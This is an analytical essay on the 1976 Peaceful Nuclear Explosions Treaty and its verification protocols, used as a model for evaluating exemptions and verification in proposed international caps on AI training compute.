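# The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty as a model for exemptions from a limit on AI

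## Why civil nuclear explosions needed a treaty of their own

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty is a 1976 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on underground nuclear explosions for civil purposes, such as digging a canal or making an underground gas store. It accompanies the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT. The 1976 treaty permits civil explosions under the same cap and gives each side the right to send observers to the other's larger ones. Its negotiators had to work out how two rival states could restrict weapon tests while permitting a useful activity that relies on the same device. Proposals for an international limit on training AI models raise a similar question, because some of their drafters want to exempt work they consider safe or beneficial.

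### What the two sides wanted from civil explosions

The Soviet Union was claiming peaceful uses for nuclear explosions as early as November 1949, when its representative at the United Nations, Andrei Vishinsky, justified its nuclear work by saying that it served to blow up mountains, turn rivers and irrigate deserts. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) makes clear that this was rhetoric. The United States set up the first actual programme, Project Plowshare, which its Atomic Energy Commission founded in the summer of 1957. The main early aim was excavation, above all of a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. Later the programme turned to natural gas. In the Rio Blanco experiment of May 1973, engineers placed three 33-kiloton explosives in a single hole, about 130 metres apart and up to two kilometres down, to break up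 dense rock and let the gas in it flow. Nordyke reports that the three Plowshare gas experiments raised production significantly above that of nearby conventional wells. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the public would not accept even small amounts of it. A commercial scheme would also have needed explosions at hundreds of wells. The United States closed Plowshare in 1977.

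The Soviet programme began later and was much larger, with 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. More than half were used either to make cavities for storing gas condensate in deep salt beds, where a very large space can stay open without collapsing, or to send shock waves through the Earth's crust so that geologists could map it. Soviet engineers also used nuclear explosions to close runaway gas wells. In 1966, a 30-kiloton explosion at the Urtabulak gas field in Uzbekistan sealed a well that had burned for almost three years.

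By the mid-1970s, the two governments had different stakes in civil nuclear explosions. A White House fact sheet, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), acknowledged that American work had found no application that was both technically feasible and economically viable, and that the United States had no plans for further experiments. The United States therefore had little use for permission to carry out civil explosions, but it wanted to make sure that they gave the Soviet Union no weapon-related benefit that the 1974 treaty ruled out, and to be able to verify this. The Soviet Union had a working programme to protect, and its opening position was that no treaty should regulate civil explosions.

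By then the two sides had swapped positions. In 1958, when the Soviet Union was campaigning for a complete test ban, its chief delegate to a Geneva conference on atomic energy denounced Plowshare, the new American programme, as a "cover" for continued bomb tests.

### The gap in the 1974 treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was a compromise. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Attempts to ban underground tests had stalled over verification. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States insisted on some on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union consistently answered that none was needed. In the spring of 1974 the two governments set the full ban aside and looked for a partial one.

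The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Each side checks the other by national technical means, which are its own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and distant seismometers. Because the strength of the seismic signal from a given yield depends on the rock, a protocol confines weapon tests to declared sites and requires both sides to exchange data on the geology there. They must also disclose the yields of two past or future tests from each testing area so that the other side can calibrate its instruments.

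Article III excludes underground explosions "for peaceful purposes" from the treaty and provides for a separate agreement, to be concluded as early as possible, to govern them. The protocol distinguishes these explosions from weapon tests by location. Every explosion at a declared test site counts as a weapon test, whatever its purpose, and Article III covers every explosion anywhere else.

On its own, this exclusion would have greatly weakened the cap. The State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a briefing for allies on the finished text of the 1976 treaty, acknowledged that it had not been possible to distinguish the technology of nuclear explosive devices used for weapons from that of devices used for civil work. A state that wanted to test a 500-kiloton warhead could have lowered it into a shaft on the route of a planned canal, announced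 a construction project and fired it. The state would have learned whether the warhead worked, while foreign seismometers would have recorded only a large explosion at the announced place, consistent with the announcement. The only treaty limit in its way would have been the 1963 rule against spreading radioactive debris beyond its own borders.

American officials took the danger seriously. The White House considered the 1974 treaty incomplete without its companion on peaceful explosions, and did not send it to the Senate until both were ready. The problem also extended beyond the superpowers, since India described its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, as a peaceful one.

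A ban on civil explosions would have closed the gap more simply, but the Soviet programme and an earlier promise stood in the way. Most states had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article V of that treaty promises those states a share of any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, without discrimination and at a price that excludes research and development costs. The nuclear powers had offered this partly in return for the states giving up nuclear weapons. The 1976 treaty therefore lets either side carry out civil explosions in a third country that asks for them, under the same limits as at home.

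### Signed in 1976, in force in 1990

Talks opened in Moscow on 7 October 1974 and took six rounds over 18 months, according to the State Department's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*. The negotiators put considerable effort into whether a civil explosion could safely exceed 150 kilotons, but found no way to allow it. They reached agreement in April 1976, and the two governments signed on 28 May. The treaty covers every civil explosion after 31 March 1976, the day the cap on weapon tests was due to begin, so that there was no gap between the two. Neither side may end the 1976 treaty while the 1974 treaty remains in force.

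Ratification took another fourteen years. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), shows how the delay began. Gerald Ford's administration submitted both treaties in July 1976, in its last months. Jimmy Carter's administration asked for hearings the following year, but by then it was also pursuing a ban on all nuclear tests, which American, British and Soviet negotiators had met in Geneva to discuss two weeks before the first hearing. Paul Warnke, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, therefore had to explain to senators why they should approve a limit of 150 kilotons while he was negotiating a complete ban. He replied that the wider talks might take longer than hoped and that it would be prudent to have a formal limit in the meantime. He also thought that a failure to ratify would make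 the Soviet government doubt the United States as a negotiating partner.

Verification was a second difficulty. Philip Habib, the under secretary of state for political affairs, told the same hearing that if the Soviet Union tested at or near 150 kilotons, the United States could not be certain whether the explosion had exceeded the cap. He judged, on the weight of the evidence, that the Soviet Union had respected the cap in the fifteen months since it was due to begin.

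The treaties did not enter into force after these hearings, and the hoped-for complete ban did not soon replace them. When they returned to the Senate on 28 June 1990, the 1976 treaty had a new protocol. The protocol cites a US–Soviet agreement of September 1987, so the negotiators must have reworked the verification rules in the late 1980s. This suggests that doubts like Habib's caused much of the later delay. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990.

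### Caps and carve-outs for AI

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes large amounts of data and adjusts the parameters step by step until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or three trillion trillion. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, though better methods steadily reduce the amount needed for a given level of ability.

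A cap on training compute limits how much computation any one training run may use. The idea of writing such a cap into a treaty goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft whose preamble ranks the dangers of AI with those of nuclear war. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in roughly a week and the upper one in about two years.

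Scher and colleagues say that they would rather limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is the available substitute, and it is practical to limit because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can in principle find and count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement must control all computing capacity large enough to break it. Their comparison of eight proposals shows that this involves many measures, from chip registries and factory inspections to cameras in data centres.

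A low cap also blocks large training runs that would do good and little harm. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals envisage an end to the restrictions for this reason, and suggests raising the limit in stages as conditions allow. A carve-out makes the benefits available while the cap is still in force, by permitting, on stated conditions, an activity that the cap would otherwise forbid or restrict. Under the carve-out in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could authorise training for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also wants to keep some training legal, either because it is small or because it is aimed at "narrow, safe domains". Barnett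 co-wrote the draft treaty, and both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, so they are evidence only that some advocates of a cap want carve-outs.

A limit on AI training raises the same difficulty that negotiators faced in 1974. A count of operations measures the size of a training run, much as a kiloton figure measures the size of an explosion, but neither shows its purpose. A developer could declare a medical model and train a general one. Barnett accepts that monitoring must therefore be able to confirm that the chips are running only approved work.

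Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and sorts them by subject: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two are not closely alike, for instance by showing which nuclear arrangements would fail for AI and why. Of the works reviewed, Hickey's 2024 study of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles comes closest to the problem of exemptions. Hickey argues that verification will depend on making permitted AI systems easier to tell from restricted ones. The review does not mention the 1976 treaty.

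*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers the 1976 treaty as one of four test ban treaties in a wider study of how states have checked each other's compliance. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training need be no harder than what states have already managed with nuclear arms. The preparation would include ways of inspecting chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and a limited inspection system that states could expand quickly. But Baker treats the 1976 treaty as another limit on explosions, not as a way to write an exemption. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as a precedent for the article that sets their own numerical cap, but the precedents they list for that article include none for its exemptions.

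No published work seems to use the 1976 treaty as a model for exemptions from a limit on AI, so other researchers have not yet had the chance to find flaws in the comparison made here.

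## Why civil explosions were given no higher limit

In the negotiations of 1974–76, the two delegations considered a higher cap for civil explosions than for weapon tests but settled on 150 kilotons for both. The most detailed draft of an AI agreement instead allows exempt work above the threshold of its ban, so the delegations' reasons for choosing a single cap are a useful test of that draft.

### What Article III permits

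Article III of the *PNE Treaty* (1976) lets each side carry out civil nuclear explosions anywhere under its control except at the declared weapon test sites. No individual explosion may exceed 150 kilotons, whether it is set off alone or in a group, and a group may total up to 1,500 kilotons. Every explosion must also be for a "peaceful application".

The treaty treats two or more explosions as a group if each follows the last within five seconds and straight lines of at most 40 kilometres each can link all their positions. Engineers digging a channel might fire a row of charges like this. State Department officials explained to allies that distant seismometers could not reliably separate explosions so close together or measure each one. Without a further rule, a state could have put a 400-kiloton explosion in the middle of a row of small ones and declared only the total. The treaty therefore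 permits a group with a total yield above 150 kilotons only if the other side can identify each explosion and determine its yield.

The treaty does not define "peaceful application", but the chief negotiators initialled an agreed statement on the term in Moscow on 13 May 1976, published in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1976). Under the statement, development testing of nuclear explosives is not a peaceful application, and a state may do it only at a weapon test site. A state also may not add to a civil explosion any facilities, instruments or procedures that serve only to test weapons or their effects. According to the White House's *Announcement of Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), the rule on testing applies even to explosives intended for civil use. An engineer with a new, cleaner explosive for digging canals would have had to try it out at a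 weapon test site, where the trial would have counted as a weapon test.

The treaty sets no higher limit for emergencies either. If a state urgently needs an explosion and cannot meet the normal notice periods, the protocol allows shorter notice but lowers the cap to 100 kilotons.

Article III ends with a clause under which the two sides will consider larger explosions "at an appropriate time to be agreed". This promised the Soviet Union only future talks. State Department officials stressed that the treaty prohibits single explosions above 150 kilotons and that permitting them would take an amendment ratified by both sides.

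### The argument for an equal cap

The State Department's briefing for allies gives the reasoning in a few sentences. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

- Nobody had been able to distinguish the technology of a civil nuclear explosive from that of a weapon.
- The two sides had agreed that civil explosions must not yield any weapons benefit that the 1974 cap ruled out.
- The negotiators had found no way to permit civil explosions above 150 kilotons without yielding such a benefit.
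- Civil explosions therefore had to stay under the same cap as weapon tests.

The White House described civil nuclear explosives and weapons as "indistinguishable" even after some 25 years of design and testing. A higher limit for civil explosions could therefore have let a country keep testing large weapons. According to the White House fact sheet *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the 1974 treaty removed the possibility of testing weapons beyond the fractional-megaton range, and both countries had conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade.

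Because civil explosions and weapon tests had the same cap, a state had little to gain by disguising a weapon test as civil work. A 140-kiloton test presented as a canal project would have taught it little that it could not have learned legally at a test site. The other side could therefore worry less about what a device was for and concentrate on its yield. If the civil cap had been higher, a state could have gained a great deal by passing off a larger weapon test as a civil project, and the treaty would have depended on detecting the deception.

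The premise about the failed search is the weakest, because failing to find a safe way to permit larger explosions does not show that none could exist. The clause on future talks is consistent with that possibility. The American side also had little to gain from finding a way, since it planned no civil explosions. But the Soviet side signed too, even though it had strong reasons to look for one.

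### Exemptions above the ban in AI proposals

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for their own cap, but Article IV(4) of their draft contains the kind of exemption that the 1976 treaty did not allow. The exemption covers safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the director-general of the agreement's technical body deems safe. For the same kinds of work between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the technical body may grant a presumption of approval. The article sets no upper limit on an exempt run. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues defend their thresholds at length but do not discuss the exemption.

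The United States and China can each veto an exemption, so it needs the tolerance of both governments, much as a larger civil explosion needed the consent of both superpowers. But both superpowers had to ratify an amendment to the 1976 treaty, whereas an AI exemption would stand if neither government objected. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same list of exempt activities but is stricter in requiring a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for each exemption. However, the United States and China could both lose such a vote.

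Other proposals set the ban higher. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared set a numerical threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, would ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup> and require a licence from 10<sup>25</sup>. A medical model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore need an exemption under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only a licence under the last two proposals. A high ban with licensing is closer to the 1976 treaty's approach, because one limit applies to every purpose. But a general model of the same size could also get a licence, so the licensing authority would have to recognise which general models were dangerous.

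### Whether a narrow model is easier to recognise than a civil explosive

Suppose a laboratory asks to train a model on protein sequences alone, using 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. Its case is better than the case for a 500-kiloton canal charge. A canal builder needs a large release of energy from a nuclear explosive, just as a weapon designer does. The laboratory wants predictions about proteins, whereas the draft is meant to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds humans at every kind of thinking. A model trained only on protein sequences has had no material from which to learn to write software or plan a campaign. The technical body can also inspect the training code and data before the run begins, because the draft obliges developers to report them for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. It may also ask for copies of the model during training and at the end.

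The main objection is that the director-general would have to predict a model's abilities to deem a run safe. Scher and colleagues propose limiting compute precisely because nobody can make such predictions confidently. The objection is weaker for a model with very narrow training data, since the data restrict what it can learn. It is stronger for a driving model, which has to cope with roadworks, police officers' gestures and passengers' requests. Its developers might therefore want to train it on text and on video of everyday life, which would give it much of the material from which general models learn.

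A narrow model can also be dangerous within its own field, for example if it helps someone design a toxin. Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" both for systems that could do catastrophic harm directly and for those that could substantially help to develop such systems. A system whose application is labelled "medical" could still be dangerous in either way.

The premise that peaceful technology is indistinguishable from dangerous technology is therefore much weaker for AI than it was for nuclear explosives. This is the best argument for treating AI differently, but it supports a narrower exemption than the one in Article IV(4), which is based on the purpose of a training run. An exemption based on training data would be easier to defend, because the data limit what a model can learn and a declared purpose does not.

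### What an exempt run leaves behind

A nuclear explosion destroys the device, but a training run produces a file that its owner can keep, copy and alter. The protein laboratory could train its model under an exemption and later continue the training on text and computer code. The draft has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any run that trains an existing model further. Scher and colleagues say this limit is meant to prevent large changes to the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, but its wording would also cover an exempt model. Further training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs no approval and has no oversight, so the owner of a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could add up to a thousandth of the original training this way.

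Whether that would be enough depends on the model. A protein model would have to learn language almost from nothing, so a little further training would probably not make it a capable general model. A driving model that already handled speech and text would be more worrying. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous system includes any system that someone could modify into one. By that standard, the director-general would have to judge what the model could become as well as what it was for. A mistake would be hard to undo, because states could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy. Miotti and colleagues deal with later changes more directly, by requiring a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they use.

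Developers also learn from carrying out an exempt run. This is the closest parallel to the weapons benefit that worried the negotiators in 1976, and the draft has a counterpart to the agreed statement. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and a separate article restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose systems. Research on specific applications is allowed as long as it does not advance general abilities. Developers with an exemption could therefore apply known methods on a large scale but not try out new ones, just as a canal builder could use a finished explosive but not test a new design.

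Developers exempted from the ban would still learn things that it denies to everyone else, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for months and how known methods behave in very large runs. Much of this would be useful to anyone who later built a general model in breach of the agreement. Under the nuclear treaty, a state could gain the equivalent knowledge only from explosions of up to 150 kilotons, whatever their purpose.

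"Safety evaluations" are the hardest item on the list. If the phrase covers training a large general model to study its dangers, it permits the AI equivalent of a development test. The 1976 negotiators restricted such tests to the weapon test sites and kept them under the cap. There may be good reasons to allow them for AI, since researchers need a model to study its dangers. But these reasons differ from those for allowing a medical model, so an agreement would do better to treat this work separately, under stricter conditions.

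### Several runs that add up to one model

The treaty's rule on group explosions solved a measurement problem. Ten 150-kiloton explosions do not show a designer how a 1,500-kiloton warhead behaves, so a large combined yield did little to weaken the cap once observers could measure each explosion separately.

Training runs can build on one another. A developer could stop just below the limit, save the model and resume later. A large model can also pass on its abilities through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. An exempt model above the limit could therefore improve many models below it, though a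 narrow one would mostly pass on narrow abilities.

The draft deals with part of this problem. It defines a training run broadly, and its lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training prevents a developer from starting a second full-sized run on the same model. But the limits in its definitions and its article on training apply to each run separately, with no total for successive runs on one model. Ten further runs of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would nearly double the training compute of a model that had taken 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each run, so this gap matters only if they judge each application on its own. A developer could also spread a single run across many small clusters of chips, none large enough to require monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible answer.

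The 1976 treaty allows a group of explosions ten times the total yield it allows a single explosion. An AI agreement would instead have to add up all the training that goes into one model, including the training of any model it learns from, and keep the total within the limit for a single run.

### How a fixed cap ages

A kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1976, so the explosions allowed under the cap did not grow, even if designers learned to get more from each test. A cap on training compute weakens faster, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would reach the ability that previously took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well above the threshold of the original ban.

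That figure comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study for its range of two to six times a year. Work on more recent models suggests a faster pace. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that produced the draft agreement, estimates that the least compute used to reach a given level of ability fell by 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025. It forecasts a lower rate for the following year, about 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

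These estimates are rough because public data on training compute are scarce and, as Epoch AI warns, developers can tune models to do well on standard tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The differences between the estimates still matter a great deal for a cap, as the table shows. The table assumes that each rate stays constant, which none of the sources predicts.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | What a 10<sup>24</sup> run is worth after three years, in today's terms | Time until an unmonitored run of 10<sup>22</sup> matches a 10<sup>24</sup> run today |
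|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 years |
| 20 times (MIRI) | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.5 years |

A cap might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured gain to the growth of training runs, because some improvements raise efficiency more in larger runs. Epoch AI cites the paper's comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If runs stopped growing, these gains would stop growing too. But the experiments were far smaller than the runs that a treaty would limit, and Epoch AI thinks that better training data also explain a good deal of the progress. Developers could keep improving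 their data under a limit on compute. Progress under a cap would therefore probably be slower than in the table, but it would not stop unless the draft's restrictions on research also worked.

Scher and colleagues expect to have to adjust their thresholds. The director-general could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but after 30 days the change would need the approval of the United States and China. Lowering a threshold would ban more useful work and increase the demand for exemptions.

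Progress could also make some exemptions unnecessary. If the compute needed for a medical model fell threefold a year, the developer of a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would have to wait about two years to train it under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, provided that the cap did not fall. The needed compute could fall even if the restrictions on general research worked, because the draft does not restrict application-specific research. An AI agreement could then follow the 1976 treaty, with one cap for all purposes and a promise to reconsider larger civil runs later.

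## What the observers could check, and what they could not see

Because the 1976 treaty set one cap for all purposes, the verifying side's main task was to make sure no single explosion exceeded 150 kilotons. The checks increased with the declared yield, so the most intrusive ones applied where cheating would be easiest. If an AI agreement exempted some training runs above its limit, verifiers would need to establish both the size of a run and its purpose.

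### How the checks grew with the yield

Under the original protocol to the *PNE Treaty*, a state planning any civil explosion had to tell the other side the explosion's purpose, place, date and yield, and the type of rock around it. For explosions above 50 kilotons, the state also had to give the position, depth and yield of each explosive, and above 75 kilotons, a detailed description of the geology. The other side would use these data to interpret readings from its national technical means. State Department officials told allies that, below 100 kilotons, the data and readings together would give adequate assurance that no explosion had broken the cap.

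Between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers could attend if both sides agreed that they were needed. They would confirm the geological data so that distant seismometers could give a better estimate of the yield. Only a group explosion could lawfully exceed 150 kilotons, and observers had a right to attend any that did and to measure each explosion in the group separately. Above 500 kilotons, they could also set up a network of seismometers around the site.

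The officials described these checks as "proportional to the possibility of evasion". A state could hide an undeclared explosion more easily among several large declared ones, and nearby seismometers would help reveal it. The officials also called the arrangement a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its territory.

A weakness of the scale was that it depended on the yield the host declared. A state that declared 90 kilotons and fired 200 would have had no observers at the site, and only distant instruments could have detected the larger yield.

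### Five explosions of 120 kilotons

Suppose the Soviet Union had planned to dig a channel with five explosions of 120 kilotons each, or 600 kilotons in all. It would have had to notify the United States at least 180 days before it began placing the explosives. Up to eight American observers could have checked the rock samples from the five holes. Later, up to 15 could have run the yield and seismic equipment and watched the preparations. They could have stayed from 20 days before placement began until eight days after the site was safe to re-enter. The seismic network could have had up to ten stations, all within 15 kilometres of an explosion.

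The observers would have measured the yield from the shock wave that the explosion sent through the surrounding rock. The larger the explosion, the further the wave travels in a given time. A sensing cable in the same hole as the explosive would have recorded the wave's speed from moment to moment. For yields of 20 kilotons or more, the protocol set the distance in metres from the end of the cable to the bottom of the explosive's canister at three times the cube root of the planned yield in kilotons. For 120 kilotons, that is about 15 metres.

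The five explosions also had to be close enough in time that each measurement finished before the shock wave from the previous explosion could disturb it. The protocol's formula used a wave speed of six metres per millisecond and a safety margin of 49 metres for explosives of this size. With holes a kilometre apart, each explosion would have had to follow the previous one within about 158 milliseconds.

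### Two sealed sets of equipment

The observers could measure the yield closely without learning what was in the canister. The protocol denied them access to the canister's interior, to information on the explosive's design, and to the equipment that controlled and fired it. They could not seek such access "by physical, visual or technical means", which also ruled out instruments that could detect what was inside through the canister's walls.

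The host therefore needed to know that the measuring equipment could do nothing except measure the yield. If the observers brought their own equipment, the two sides had to follow these steps:

1. At least 150 days before the host began to put the explosives in place, the observers' side lent it a sample set with design information and instructions, unless it had already done so for an earlier explosion.
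2. At least 35 days before, the observers' side delivered two more sets, identical to the sample, in sealed containers.
3. The host chose one set for the explosion, added its own seals and took it to the site. It could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion.
4. The observers showed that the chosen set worked. The host's staff could watch them use it, and lowered the sensing cables into the holes while the observers watched.
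5. Two recorders in the set took down the same data. After the explosion, both sides received copies, and a random draw decided which recorder the observers took home. The host could keep the remaining equipment for up to 30 days.

The protocol does not give reasons for these steps, but they fit two likely fears. The host would have worried about a hidden instrument that could reveal the device's design by picking up its radiation or electrical signals. If the observers hid one in a single set, the host had an even chance of keeping that set as the spare and finding the instrument. If they hid one in both, the host could find it whichever set it kept. The observers would have worried that the host might alter the equipment to show too low a yield. The seals, and the observers' custody of the chosen set at the site, protected against this.

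The host's staff took the photographs that the observers asked for, using instant cameras supplied by the observers' side, and each side received a copy.

### What the 1990 protocol changed

The treaty entered into force with the new protocol of June 1990. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview of the *PNE Treaty*, the two governments had agreed in 1987 to strengthen the verification rules. The new protocol, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, lowers the yield at which observers may attend and removes the need for the host's agreement to their presence at any explosion.

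| Planned total yield | 1976 protocol | 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 kilotons | Data exchange | Notice of the time of the explosion |
| Above 35, up to 50 | Data exchange | Data exchange; on-site inspection by right |
| Above 50, up to 100 | More detailed data exchange | Yield measurement or on-site inspection by right |
| Above 100, up to 150 | Observers if both sides agree | Yield measurement or on-site inspection by right |
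| Above 150, up to 500 (groups only) | Observers by right, measuring each yield | Allowed only once the sides agree on procedures; yield measurement and seismic network by right |
| Above 500, up to 1,500 (groups only) | The same, with a seismic network | As in the row above |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview gives the new threshold for the seismic network as 50 kilotons, but the protocol sets it at 150. Under the new rules, on-site inspectors check the rock, the hole and the placing of the explosive, but do not measure the yield.

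An explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, so it looks smaller from a distance. To prevent either side from disguising a large explosion this way, the new protocol also forbids explosions above 35 kilotons in cavities larger than 20,000 cubic metres unless the two sides agree on how to verify them.

Observers were still barred from seeing inside the canister, and the rule on two identical sets of equipment also remained. The sensing cable could now end three metres from the canister, and the host could now demand changes to any equipment that threatened secrecy or the containment of the explosion. Neither side has carried out a civil explosion since the treaty entered into force, so the protocols show what two rivals were willing to accept but not how well the rules would have worked.

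### Measuring the size of a training run

Inspectors can learn something about training compute without examining the model, just as the treaty's observers could measure a yield from outside the canister. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre and knows their speed can work out the most computation they could have done in a given time. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 H100 chips need about 12 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If such a cluster has run for only a week, the inspector can tell that it hasn't broken the ban without seeing any code or weights (the model's parameters).

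This method does not work for a large data centre. One with 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours, and much of that might be inference (running a finished model for users). The draft agreement limits training but lets existing AI services continue, so inspectors would have to work out which operations belonged to a training run before they could measure it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe several ways to check how a data centre's chips have been used. The data centre could keep a register of what each chip had done, and inspectors could check enough entries to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a prohibited run. To check an entry, they could repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. Nobody would need to read the code and data, but they would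 have to enter a second data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Limits on the connections between chips are more like the shock-wave sensor, because they need no access to code. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. Many such groups could serve users but not efficiently train one large model together. But 128 H100 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on their own in about three months, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would require smaller groups. An exempt run above the ban would also need the fast connections that this method removes.

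A third possibility is a secure processor beside each chip, which would compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on hardware mechanisms of this general kind and expected them to take another two to five years.

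Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites than hidden ones, because inspectors could cut the power at a declared site if every other check left them in doubt. They expect an agreement to fail first through hidden sites, as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites may miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100 chips, and a secret training run produces no signal comparable to an explosion's seismic waves. Hidden sites are a problem for the ban with or without exemptions, since a developer who applies for an exemption has to declare the site.

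### Confirming what a run is for

The nuclear observers could judge the purpose of an explosion from its surroundings. For a group of explosions totalling more than 150 kilotons, the 1976 protocol let them visit places within ten kilometres to confirm that the site was consistent with the stated purpose. A real canal project would have had earthworks, roads and a plausible route. If the host deceived the observers, its gain was limited because each explosion had the same yield cap as a weapons test.

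A data centre offers no such clues to its purpose. The same chips, cables and cooling could be used for a protein model or a general chatbot, and observers could not reliably tell which from the power readings. The evidence is in the training data, the code and the finished model, which correspond to the design information that the nuclear observers were forbidden to see.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would open all of this to inspection. The technical body's staff examine all the training code and data of any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP under supervision, with a log of who has seen what and safeguards against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, but the technical body can obtain copies of the model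 and can halt a run that shows worrying abilities. Article IV(4) requires the body to oversee exempt runs above the ban's threshold but sets out no separate procedures, so the same checks would presumably apply.

A nuclear treaty with equivalent rules would have let the observers open the canister and take a copy of the device. The approved list makes disclosure less harmful, because a developer limited to known techniques has fewer secret methods to lose. But the developer's data and its experience of running thousands of chips together would still be valuable to a rival. Scher and colleagues count the possible leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

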